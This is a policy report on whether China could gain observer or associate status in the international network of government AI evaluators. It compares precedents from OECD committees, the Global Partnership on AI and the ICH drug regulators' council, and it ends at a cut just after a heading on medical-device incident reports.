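# Observer and associate status for China in AI evaluator networks: precedents from regulatory clubs

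## The AI evaluator network and China's absence from it

Several governments run bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice mount a cyberattack, and check how well the models' safeguards hold. Nine countries and the European Union have linked their testing bodies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). China is not a member, although Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models.

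Could the AI evaluator network partially admit China, and what would that mean in practice? Regulators in other fields have faced much the same question. Several bodies of drug regulators, nuclear regulators and financial authorities give outsiders limited status, which opens some meetings and documents to them but not others. China has held positions of this kind.

### What evaluators do, and why they compare methods

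An evaluator here means a government or government-backed body that does this kind of testing. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two, called AI safety institutes, in November 2023, and other governments followed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described three jobs for them: technical research, guidance for government and industry, and work with AI companies to test models before release. Most of them had no power to make a company cooperate. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) compared the founding members and found that only the EU's AI Office had significant regulatory authority.

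Testing an AI model requires judgement. In *Best Practice* (2026), the members of the Network, which abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, set out the steps in order. The evaluator first decides what question the test should answer, then defines the capability it wants to measure and picks test items that measure it. Next it fixes a protocol for how to put the items to the model, with what settings, and how to score the answers. It then uses elicitation techniques, such as better prompts or added tools, to bring out the most the model can do. An evaluator that does too little elicitation may report that a model lacks an ability it has. Tuning prompts too closely to the test items also produces a misleading score.

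Suppose two evaluators put the same chemistry questions to the same model. One asks each question once, while the other refines its prompts until the model stops refusing and understands the task. Their scores will probably differ, and the difference will come from the testers. The NAAIMES guidance is to keep the scoring identical across models but to let prompts vary where the aim is to find each model's best performance. The members had met the problem early. NIST, in *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International...* (2024), reported that small differences in method could affect results in the first joint testing exercise, a trial in which several evaluators run agreed tests on the same model. (NIST is the US standards institute, and it houses the American evaluator.)

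Members also have a commercial reason to cooperate. A company that has to prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions faces costs that CSIS called often prohibitive. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, suggested in *Safer together* (2024) that members might eventually recognise one another's results, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in another.

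To make their results comparable, though, evaluators have to share some knowledge that they would not want a rival to have, which explains much of the difficulty over China. Adan and colleagues list elicitation techniques among the things an evaluator might want to keep to itself, because others could use them to build more powerful systems.

### The Network

The plan for a network dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where a group of governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had, but they joined only through the EU.

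The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), a one-page text that carries the body's original name, describes the Network as "a forum" for technical expertise and lists four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and inclusion. Under inclusion, the founders promised to engage countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". They hedged most of their promises, including the plan to share results from domestic evaluations, with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

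The United States was the Network's first chair. Soon afterwards, the Trump administration took office with more interest in AI's opportunities than in its risks, and in June 2025 it renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network's members continued to meet, in Vancouver in July 2025, as the European Commission reported in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), and in San Diego that December, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS.

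At San Diego, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), presented this as a new focus on the science of testing and announced that Britain would act as Network Coordinator. The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) by UK AISI, the British evaluator now called the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as at the launch. Their next subject is testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

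The British account of the Network's purpose, which is about public trust and adoption, would allow a Chinese evaluator to take part, and a narrower, more technical Network might make that easier. By contrast, NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST did not name China, but Chinese participation is hard to imagine given that aim.

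### A club without a published rulebook

The mission statement has no rules on voting, admitting new members or grades of membership. Timing may explain this, since NIST called the ten members "initial" at the launch and said they would go on to discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence". Adan and colleagues, writing just before the San Francisco meeting, found no secretariat and no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions. They thought the Network was better understood as "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". The Future Society urged the members to use that first meeting to settle criteria and terms for membership.

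If the members did so, they have not published the result. Their public statements since then mention a coordinator and, in Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* (2026), a meeting of directors. The statements describe areas of consensus but never mention a vote. The Seoul statement of July 2026 does not mention a charter or any status other than member, and as of December 2026 no later text appears to have changed this. The ten members may well have unpublished internal terms of reference.

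No published rule excludes China from the network. But the network has no observer seat and no procedure for applying for one, so its members would have to create any limited status for China.

### How China came to be outside

China took part in the summit that produced the first evaluators, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government invited China despite fierce opposition, reportedly including from some American officials. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. China signed the closing declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI.

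According to Adan and colleagues, the organisers of the Bletchley summit invited Chinese government representatives to some meetings but not all. Adan and colleagues do not list which ones, so Bletchley is a precedent for dividing a summit by session but offers little guidance on which sessions to restrict. Still, a Chinese delegation was present for part of the summit where the history of AI evaluators began.

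Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. China did not sign the governments' statement that led to the Network. Six months later the organisers did not invite it to San Francisco, as Elmgren and Guest reported in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (2024). Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had said in September that officials were still working out which scientists might come, and individual experts from Chinese institutions did join some of the meetings, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. These experts gained some access without China having any status.

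Politics, probably on both sides, best explains why China was left out, though this is informed guesswork because nobody involved has publicly explained the decision. Washington was wary of working with China on AI. In China, bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national institute, and the government risked embarrassment if it copied a Western model to join a Western-led club and then got no invitation. DigiChina thought China's lack of a safety institute was at least part of the reason, but Elmgren and Guest pointed out that Kenya and Australia were both invited without having one at the time. China's missing signature from Seoul doesn't explain its exclusion either, since Kenya had not signed.

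### CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart

China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, three months after the San Francisco meeting, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The event's programme described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. The document CnAISDA presented there calls for the United Nations to be the central platform for AI governance, with safety institutes around the world sharing best practices alongside it.

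It is a coalition of existing institutions, a form that Canada and France have also used. DigiChina found eight of them on its website:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies the address and telephone number
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a government-backed research centre
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also government-backed
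- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the launch

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of the association, draws on dozens of interviews and concludes that its main function is to represent China abroad. The influential people around it include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. CnAISDA's exact place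 in the Chinese state is still unclear.

CnAISDA does not test models itself. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by mid-2025.

Some member institutions do run tests, however. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes the new round launched this year. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI published a study of severe risks from Chinese and foreign models, using the British institute's testing software, Inspect. BAAI has worked with Singapore, a Network member, on adversarial testing. Singer and colleagues cautioned that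 the quality of the Chinese evaluations is sometimes hard to judge, and in their follow-up they still rated the field in China as far less developed than in the United States and Britain.

An invitation to CnAISDA would therefore reach a representative office, while the technical staff work at the institutions behind it. Two of those institutions would also draw immediate security objections. The United States added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, in March 2025, and the China Center for Information Industry Development does some work for the military industry. China is not alone in lacking an obvious single body to send. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation either, and that this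 complicates the talks the two governments are preparing.

### Degrees of membership

A full member of a regulatory club has every right the body grants, including the right to take part in its decisions. Most clubs make those decisions in a plenary, the meeting of all members. An observer is an outsider who may attend some or all meetings but cannot vote. An associate is an outsider with more rights than an observer. Partial status means any standing below full membership.

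The terms "observer" and "associate" mean different things in different organisations. At the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, an associate takes part in decisions. In the three-grade scheme that Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network, an associate would follow the decisions without a vote, and even an observer could join a working group, a small group of experts that drafts a text or carries out a project. If China became an observer of the Network, the title would matter less than which meetings the seat covered, which documents came with it, whether it extended to the working groups, and who could take it away.

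## OECD committees and their three grades of participation

The OECD has written rules that answer most of these questions. China is not one of its 38 members, but OECD committees on tax, steel, digital policy and other subjects regularly invite non-members to take part. The terms are in the *Revised Resolution of the Council on Partnerships in OECD Bodies* (OECD, 2022), adopted in July 2022. The Council is the OECD's governing body, and every member has a seat on it.

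The OECD calls a non-member that takes part in committee work a partner. A partner joins a committee as an invitee, a participant or an associate, and can hold different grades in different committees. The rules cover committees and their working parties but not the Council, so no grade gives a partner a seat there.

### What each grade allows

The table combines the terms of the resolution with the OECD's fee list for 2026. The bureau is the committee's steering group.

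| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invites | The committee, once the Council has cleared the partner | The committee, once the Council has approved | The committee, once the Council has approved |
| Meetings | One at a time, sometimes only for certain items | All | All, normally including working parties |
| Closed items | Confidential items; talks on new OECD members or on countries joining legal instruments that the invitee has not joined | Same as for an invitee | Talks on new OECD members or on countries joining legal instruments that the associate has not joined; anything else the invitation excludes |
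| Right to speak | At the chair's discretion | Yes | Yes |
| Right to propose agenda items | None given | Yes | Yes |
| Seat on the bureau | No | No | Possible |
| Part in decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Do conclusions bind it? | No | Only if it expressly agrees | Yes, unless it states otherwise |
| Annual fee | None | €14,100 for a committee, €4,800 for a working party alone | Usually €67,400 or €26,700, as the committee chooses |

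The main difference between an invitee and a participant is that an invitee needs a new invitation for each meeting, while a participant can attend everything by default except items the chair marks confidential.

Marking work confidential does not exclude an associate from it. To reserve part of their work, members must write the exception into the invitation, which can exclude "any other activities" they choose. A committee could therefore admit an associate to nearly all its work and exclude it from one area, provided the committee decides this before issuing the invitation.

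Participants must also contribute actively and supply information the committee asks for. Associates must show through their policies that they share the committee's goals, and they must join the legal instruments it names, which are mostly formal recommendations. For a large government, joining these instruments is probably a bigger obstacle than paying the fee.

The resolution has no clause on which documents each grade receives. The terms are clearer for countries negotiating to join the OECD. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan Trade Committee*, these candidates can attend all discussions except confidential sessions and read the related documents, but they have no part in decisions. The rules on meetings let participants attend much the same discussions, so they probably receive much the same documents.

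### How partners get in, and how members can stop them

Each committee sets out which outsiders would be useful to it and on what terms. It then draws up a participation plan, which lists its partners and their grades. The plan goes to the External Relations Committee, which handles relations with non-members, and then to the Council. The Council approves it by mutual agreement, so one determined member can block it.

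A committee can use a faster procedure to add an invitee or a participant. It notifies the members, and the change goes through after 15 days unless one of them asks for more time or a discussion. Every proposal to add or remove an associate, however, goes on the External Relations Committee's agenda.

An outsider can also apply on its own initiative, but this is the riskiest route. The secretariat notifies the members, and the application fails if any one of them objects within 15 days. The resolution does not require the objector to give a reason. A country with one firm opponent among the 38 members would do better to find a committee willing to propose it. The opponent could still refuse in the Council, but it would then be overruling a committee that wanted the country as a partner.

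Participant and associate status normally has no end date, although committees review their plans at least every two years. Either side can end the arrangement with twelve months' notice. A committee can suspend a partner sooner for repeatedly failing to meet its obligations, such as paying its fee. An invitee has no comparable protection, because the committee can stop inviting it.

A notice period gives participants little protection in a crisis, as the OECD's response to the war in Ukraine showed. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion began, the Council told the secretary-general to stop all invitations to Russia in bodies where it was an invitee (OECD 2022). Eleven days later, the Council suspended Russia and Belarus from OECD bodies with immediate effect, according to a further statement (OECD 2022).

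Belarus was an invitee at the Steel Committee and an associate in the OECD's project on corporate tax avoidance. The higher grade did not delay its suspension. The Council cited the aggression against Ukraine rather than unpaid fees or missed meetings, so it presumably relied on its general authority over the organisation. The resolution it adopted four months later has no clause on political suspensions. The 2025 version of the OECD's *Participation Plan Committee on Fiscal Affairs* still lists Belarus as an associate, with a footnote recording the suspension.

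### Key Partners

China can take part in the OECD's work more easily than most non-members. Since 2007 the OECD has treated Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as Key Partners, according to its 2018 brochure *Active with the People's Republic of China*. These are large economies that the organisation wants involved in its daily work. They join policy discussions, take part in regular surveys and appear in the OECD's statistical databases, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*.

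Key Partner status matters mostly for procedure. A committee can invite a Key Partner as an invitee or participant without asking the Council first, and only has to record the invitation in its plan for information. In effect, the Council already approved these invitations when it named the five countries. Associate status still needs the Council's approval each time. The OECD also expects every committee to engage with the five.

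A member that wanted to keep China out of the two lower grades would therefore have to win the argument in the committee. It could not wait for the matter to reach the Council, though it could with an ordinary applicant.

### Where China stands

China's standing is modest, given how easily committees can invite it. The table shows its grade in eight committees and higher grades that the OECD had offered but China had not accepted by the date of the plan.

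| Committee | China's grade | Offer not accepted | Plan dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | Invitee | None | March 2023 |
| Digital policy | Invitee | Participant (2006) | May 2023 |
| Investment | Invitee | Associate in a roundtable on freedom of investment (2009) | September 2024 |
| Nuclear energy | Invitee | Participant in the regulators' committee | May 2025 |
| Trade | Invitee | None | November 2025 |
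| Environment | Invitee; participant in a joint working party on tax | Associate in a project on carbon mitigation (2022) | November 2025 |
| Science and technology | Participant | None | December 2025 |
| Tax | Participant; associate in three bodies or projects | Associate in the carbon mitigation project (2022), which it shares with the environment committee | September 2025 |

Steel is the most awkward case. Groeneweg (2026), the Steel Committee's chair, reported in *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* that China's share of the world's excess capacity had passed 50% in late 2025 and that the surplus was driving down prices and profits. Yet the OECD's *Participation Plan Steel Committee* lists China only as an invitee, while Brazil, an associate since 1996, takes part in decisions. The committee can discuss Chinese steel without China present whenever it chooses.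 China also joined a separate forum on steel capacity but later left.

The resolution is supposed to prevent partners from staying in the lowest grade by default. If a committee has invited a partner repeatedly for four years or more and still doesn't propose it as a participant, the committee has to give the reasons in its plan. The published plans for steel and trade include no reasons for China. Perhaps China has not attended often enough for the rule to apply, or perhaps the OECD leaves the explanation out of the public version.

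China has participated most fully in the OECD's work on tax. In 2013 the OECD began a project on base erosion and profit shifting, the methods multinational companies use to move profits on paper to places with low taxes. The Council invited China and seven other large economies as associates on 11 July, and China accepted within three weeks. Associates in the project are called "members" and are expected to support its outcome unless they state otherwise. China signed the resulting tax convention in 2017.

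China later also became an associate in the working party on exchange of information between tax authorities, in 2014, and in the Forum on Tax Administration, where the heads of tax agencies compare practice, in 2024. It remains a participant in the tax committee and the other bodies under it. China had an interest in this subject because the rules would affect how much tax it could collect from foreign companies. The project also let it take part in decisions early, which may explain why it accepted so quickly.

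China's seat on the science committee is older but has not led to a higher grade. In March 2002 the OECD announced that China had become an observer on its science and technology committee. This was the first time China had asked for and received observer status on any OECD committee, according to Times Higher Education's *OECD Welcomes China as an Observer to its Committee* (2002). The OECD's *Participation Plan Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy* now lists China as a participant in all the committee's bodies. South Africa, another Key Partner, became an associate in one of them, the Global Science Forum, in 2023. To become an associate there too, China would have to convince the members that it is committed to principles such as freedom of inquiry and openness.

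In nuclear energy, China is an invitee under agreements between the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and three Chinese bodies: the China Atomic Energy Authority, the National Nuclear Safety Administration and the National Energy Administration. The OECD's *Participation Plan Steering Committee for Nuclear Energy* records an open invitation for China to become a participant in the Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities, where safety regulators meet. India is already a participant in that committee.

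Members' hostility doesn't easily explain why China left these offers unaccepted, since the members made them. Cost doesn't explain all of them either. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan Investment Committee*, associates in the freedom of investment roundtable pay nothing, yet China had gone 15 years without accepting the invitation. The OECD's *Participation Plan Environment Policy Committee* shows that the carbon project costs a G20 country €50,000 a year, and that South Africa joined it while China did not.

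China has not explained these decisions publicly. Plausibly, it sees too little benefit in moving up because it can already attend many meetings as an invitee, without paying or having to supply information. India has not taken up the same offers in digital policy, investment and carbon mitigation, so the reluctance is not unique to China.

### From invitee to associate: the Digital Policy Committee

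The Digital Policy Committee makes a good example because its plan also covers a working party on AI governance. That working party consists mainly of national officials responsible for AI policy, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*, and it oversees work on national AI policies, impact assessment and foresight. China is already an invitee, but suppose it were starting from nothing. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan Digital Policy Committee* and the general rules, it would go through these steps:

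1. The committee decides that China's attendance would help its work and adds China to its invitee list. Since China is a Key Partner, the committee does not need the Council's approval. It would need it for Kenya, say.
2. The committee or the working party invites China to a single meeting, or to certain items. China pays nothing and stays away from confidential items.
3. The committee invites China to become a participant. China accepts in a letter to the secretariat and begins to pay €14,100 a year.
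4. China attends regularly and contributes for "a significant period of time". The committee decides in each case how long that is.
5. China shows that it has developed digital policies, can enforce its rules and can supply data for the committee's main databases. It also joins 13 OECD legal instruments, among them the privacy guidelines, the principles for internet policymaking and the recommendation on AI.
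6. The committee proposes China as an associate. The External Relations Committee discusses the proposal, and the Council has to approve it by mutual agreement.
7. China and the secretariat exchange letters. The fee rises to €26,700, and China gains a part in decisions and the right to stand for the bureau.

China could have moved to the third step at any time since 2006 by accepting a written invitation. Brazil received an invitation on the same day and did not accept until 2018.

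The fifth step is much harder. The OECD's March 2018 list of instruments that China had joined includes none of the 13, although some of them, including the 2019 AI recommendation, are newer than the list. Seeking to join the privacy guidelines or the internet principles would invite members to compare those texts with Chinese law and practice, and some might use the comparison as grounds to refuse. The committee had no associates when it last revised this plan, in May 2023, so no current partner had completed all the steps.

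The Council can offer a shorter route by making an outsider an associate in one project, on terms written for that project, as it did with profit shifting. The criteria for joining the carbon project are an interest in cutting emissions and a willingness to share data, with no list of legal instruments to join. A committee that wanted Chinese cooperation on one technical question could use this route and leave the rest of its work closed to China.

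### The Global Partnership on AI

The OECD also runs the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which has its own rules. GPAI began in 2020 with 15 founding members and partnered with the OECD in July 2024. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Brazil and India are members, but China is not.

GPAI has no lower grade for members from outside the OECD. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) promised all members an "equal footing" in discussions, decisions and the choice of new members. The OECD's 2026 fee list includes a rate of €20,500 for associates in the partnership, which suggests that a member such as India is formally an associate. The two descriptions are compatible because the 2022 resolution lets a committee call its associates "members" if the Council agrees.

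Besides paying dues of about €20,000 a year, a country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts in the subject. The existing members then decide by consensus. The United States is a member, so China could not join without American agreement.

The conditions leave members considerable room for judgement. In February 2026 GPAI welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia and described further expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective. Three years earlier, Saudi Arabia was an invitee at the Digital Policy Committee, the same grade as China. A low grade in one OECD body does not rule out full membership of another, if that body's members want the country to join.

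Non-members can attend the GPAI plenary as observers, who join the discussion but not the decisions. The plenary must approve each observer country by consensus, and the concept note has no exemption for Key Partners. On paper, China would find it harder to become an observer at GPAI than a participant in an ordinary OECD committee. Ministers can also invite an outside country to discuss a particular theme, and an applicant may take part in some meetings while members consider its application.

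GPAI's expert community is easier to enter. Its more than 500 specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society carry out projects in working groups. Member countries nominate experts, but the secretariat can invite others to balance regions and disciplines. A specialist from a Chinese evaluator could in principle join a working group this way, even though China has no status in the partnership.

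## Drug regulators: observer seats and promotion at the ICH

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree technical standards, works in almost the opposite way to GPAI. An outside regulator can become an observer fairly easily, but observers are not entitled to send experts to the working groups. Unlike the Network, the ICH has tests for promoting an observer to full member. China's drug regulator became a member in 2017 and joined the committee that oversees the ICH's operations a year later.

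### What the ICH does

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to show each country's regulator that the drug is safe, effective and consistently made. If every regulator requires different evidence, the company has to repeat its studies. The ICH writes guidelines on what evidence to collect and how to present it, including how to run clinical trials, test whether a drug decays in storage, and format an application. Regulators that belong to the ICH adopt the guidelines and are expected to implement them (EMA, *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals*).

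Regulators and drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded the ICH in April 1990. By 2021 it had produced 67 guidelines, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). A working group drafts each guideline. The members, including the industry associations, endorse the technical text, and the regulators then release it for public consultation. After the working group has dealt with the comments, the regulators adopt a final version and implement it in their own jurisdictions.

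### The 2015 reform

For 25 years the ICH was an informal conference controlled by its founders. On 23 October 2015 it became an association under Swiss law. In *ICH Reform*, its Assembly chair, Lindström-Gommers (2016), explained that continuing informally would have been difficult with more countries taking part. The Network would face a similar problem if it expanded.

The reform gave the main decisions to an Assembly of all members, which admits new members and observers and normally acts by consensus. If consensus fails, the Assembly can vote, though industry members have no vote on adopting guidelines. The other members can therefore outvote a single opponent, whereas one opponent in the OECD Council can block a partner.

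The founders kept permanent seats on the Management Committee, which handles money and administration, oversees the working groups and recommends new topics. They could therefore open the Assembly to newcomers and still help run the organisation day to day.

The ICH had 8 members and 2 observers in 2015. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), a report by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic.

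### What an observer may do

*ICH Looks to Global Expansion* (Brennan, 2016) reports that Cathy Parker of Health Canada called the criteria for observers "quite basic" at a public consultation. Observers may attend Assembly meetings at their own expense, but they have no vote and no automatic right to appoint experts to working groups. The ICH expects them to attend regularly but imposes no duties on them, and only members pay membership fees.

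The World Health Organization and IFPMA, an international federation of drug manufacturers, have a stronger form of observer status. They had observed the old steering committee since 1990, and the reform made them "standing observers" and kept their existing rights. IFPMA's *How we are contributing to global pharmaceutical standards* (2024) lists those rights: the federation can send two non-voting delegates to meetings of both the Assembly and the Management Committee, and appoint one expert and one alternate to each working group. More than 40 of its people sit in over 20 groups.

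The restriction on ordinary observers is looser in practice than it sounds. Of the 759 experts in ICH working groups in May 2021, 64 came from ordinary observers and 31 from the two standing observers. Members supplied nearly all the rest. The ICH evidently accepts an observer's expert when it thinks one would be useful, but it doesn't have to.

### From observer to member

Lindström-Gommers set out what a regulator must have done before it can become a member:

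1. It has regularly attended ICH meetings, including at least three in the previous two years.
2. It has appointed experts to a certain number of working groups.
3. It has implemented three guidelines: Q1 on stability testing, Q7 on the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 on good clinical practice, which covers how to run a trial and protect the people in it.

The Assembly then decides whether to admit the applicant. The ICH usually amends its rules twice a year, so some details may have changed since 2016. The three guidelines were still the minimum when Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025 (SBE News, 2025). The ICH published a revised Q1 in November 2026 (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026), and future applicants will presumably have to implement the new text.

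The requirement to supply experts is hard for an observer to meet because it has no right to appoint any. When Singapore became a member in 2017, it gained "first rights", alongside other members, to join expert working groups, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *HSA Singapore got recognition as Regulatory Member in ICH* (2017). This suggests that observers get the places members leave free. In principle, members could hold back an observer they did not want as a member by leaving no places for its experts.

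Implementing the guidelines is probably the most demanding test, because the regulator has to change its practice at home before it can vote. It also lets members judge the applicant on something other than its politics.

Promotion takes some regulators much longer than others. Turkey became an observer in 2018 and a member in 2020 (Mezher, 2020, *ICH updates on upcoming guidelines, adds new participants*). South Africa took nine years. India and Russia, observers since 2016, were still observers in 2021. Even Britain, which had belonged to the ICH through the EU, was an observer after Brexit before returning as a full member, according to GMP Compliance's *MHRA (UK) now also a full ICH Member*.

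The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), another club of drug regulators, also has written rules for promotion. Its *Terms of Reference and Rules of Procedure* (2026) has one appendix on becoming an associate member and another on how associates become full members.

### Election to the Management Committee

The Assembly can elect up to four regulators to join the permanent members on the Management Committee for three-year terms, by secret ballot and simple majority. Zhou (2021), who ran the Chinese regulator's ICH office, described the criteria for candidates in *Report on Virtual ICH Inchon Meeting*. The ICH sorts its guidelines into three tiers. The table compares the 2021 criteria for the committee with those for membership.

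| | Membership | Management Committee, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | At least three meetings in two years | Regular attendance at all meetings over four years |
| Experts | A certain number of working groups | At least two working groups |
| Tier 1: the three entry guidelines | All three | Already a condition of membership |
| Tier 2: five guidelines on safety reports, medical terminology and the format of applications | None | At least three, and the rest by 2023 |
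| Tier 3: the remaining guidelines | None | At least half |

The Management Committee assesses each candidate's record of implementing the guidelines before it can join the committee, and an independent body, the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), must confirm the result. The ICH had already used an outside surveyor in 2019 to study how well members and observers were implementing its guidelines, and it published the results.

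Implementation is hard to measure, even with an outside check. A regulator can translate a guideline and announce that it applies, but the ICH also wants to know whether the regulator's reviewers follow it consistently. Zhou called that a very complex question, to be settled case by case.

The requirements were easier to meet at the first election, in 2018. Several Tier 2 guidelines called for expensive computer systems that took a long time to build, so the Management Committee decided to require full implementation of only one of them and partial implementation of the others. Tellner, who sat on the committee for EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, mentioned this decision while describing China's preparations in *Overview of ICH and industry support to implementation of ICH guidelines* (2018), two months before the vote. The easier test presumably applied to every candidate, but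 it clearly helped China.

### How China got in

China's regulator had worked with the ICH long before it joined. It belonged to the Global Cooperation Group, which the ICH set up in 1999 for contact with regulators outside the founding regions. In 2011 the ICH opened its expert working groups to outside regulators for the first time. The four that supplied experts were China, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan (which sits in the ICH as "Chinese Taipei"), according to Pink Sheet's *ICH allows first non-ICH regulators into QSE working groups; guidelines progress announced*.

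China had also begun to use the guidelines. It issued its own version of the ICH's common application format in 2010 and rules on safety reports in 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Innovation The Big Winner As China Joins ICH*. Tellner says the regulator had translated all the ICH guidelines several years before 2018.

In its 2015 reform, the ICH invited former members of the cooperation group to become observers automatically. Taiwan, India, South Korea, Russia and Singapore were all observers by mid-2016. China is missing from the full list of observers in *ICH Adds 14 New Observers, Adopts New Guidelines at Lisbon Meeting* (Brennan, 2016) and from Lindström-Gommers's list that October. It was also not among the observers that the Assembly approved in November, according to *ICH Offers Updates on New Members, Progress on Guidelines* (Brennan, 2017).

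The Assembly voted China in as a regulatory member at its next meeting, in Montreal in May and June 2017 (Mezher 2017, *ICH Plans Work on Clinical Trials Guideline Revision, Pediatric Extrapolation*). China therefore almost certainly never held a regular observer seat. It could have received one between the two meetings, but there is no sign that it did.

Neither China nor the ICH seems to have explained publicly how China passed the attendance test. As Lindström-Gommers stated the test, a regulator had to have attended meetings, but not necessarily as an observer. South Korea became an observer in 2016 and a member that November. It could not have attended three Assembly meetings in between, so the ICH must have either counted earlier attendance or relaxed the rule.

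China could have attended as an "ad hoc observer", a status the ICH grants by invitation. Its experts may also have earned the credit in working groups, since the equivalent test for industry associations counted working group meetings. Or the Assembly may have been lenient with a country it wanted as a member. At the consultation in May 2016, Parker had singled out China's regulator as one the ICH should share expertise with, because China had become a global hub for drug manufacturing. Attendance by invitation seems the simplest explanation, but leniency is hard to rule out because the ICH relaxed a test for the Management Committee a year later.

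China had strong reasons of its own to join. Weng (2017), who worked at the Chinese embassy in Washington but spoke in a personal capacity, described them at a workshop in the United States in *CFDA Reform and ICH Membership*. Of 291 new drugs that reached the American market between 2004 and 2014, only 79 were available in China, and new drugs typically arrived three to five years late. In 2015 China's drug evaluation centre had a serious backlog and 120 reviewers. By 2017 it had 600. Membership would bring foreign drugs in sooner and expose Chinese companies to competition, which Weng summed up as "survival of the fittest".

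The United States welcomed China's entry. In May 2017 Bi Jingquan, the head of China's regulator, met Theresa Mullin, an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who also held a senior post in the ICH. After China joined, Mullin called its membership a significant milestone, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *China Joins ICH Global Harmonization Efforts* (2017). Hale's *China Joins ICH as Full Regulatory Member, Pledges to Implement Guidelines* reports that China had pledged to bring its regulators, companies and research institutions gradually into line with the ICH's standards.

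In June 2018 the Assembly elected China, Singapore and South Korea to the Management Committee, as recorded in Swissmedic's *ICH Assembly in Kobe, Japan, 2 to 7 June 2018* (2018). China had been a member for only a year, so if the four-year attendance test already applied, the ICH must have counted meetings from before China joined. China won a second term in 2021, when only three regulators stood for the four elected seats.

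China seems to have kept its pledge, at least formally. Its regulator held 54 training events on ICH guidelines for more than 23,000 trainees between 2018 and 2020. By June 2024 it had broadly adopted 68 of the ICH's 71 guidelines, according to vaccine.vip's *中国 ICH 指南官方翻译和适用公告* (2024), which cites a talk by the drug evaluation centre.

This is very different from China's record at the OECD, where it did not take up several invitations to higher grades. The ICH offered China a vote on standards it had already begun to adopt, while an observer seat would have added little to the contact it already had. Hong Kong's regulator, which is separate, did become an observer, in October 2023, and the city's health secretary said this would help it keep up with the latest developments, according to the South China Morning Post.

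### The exchange of incident reports on medical devices

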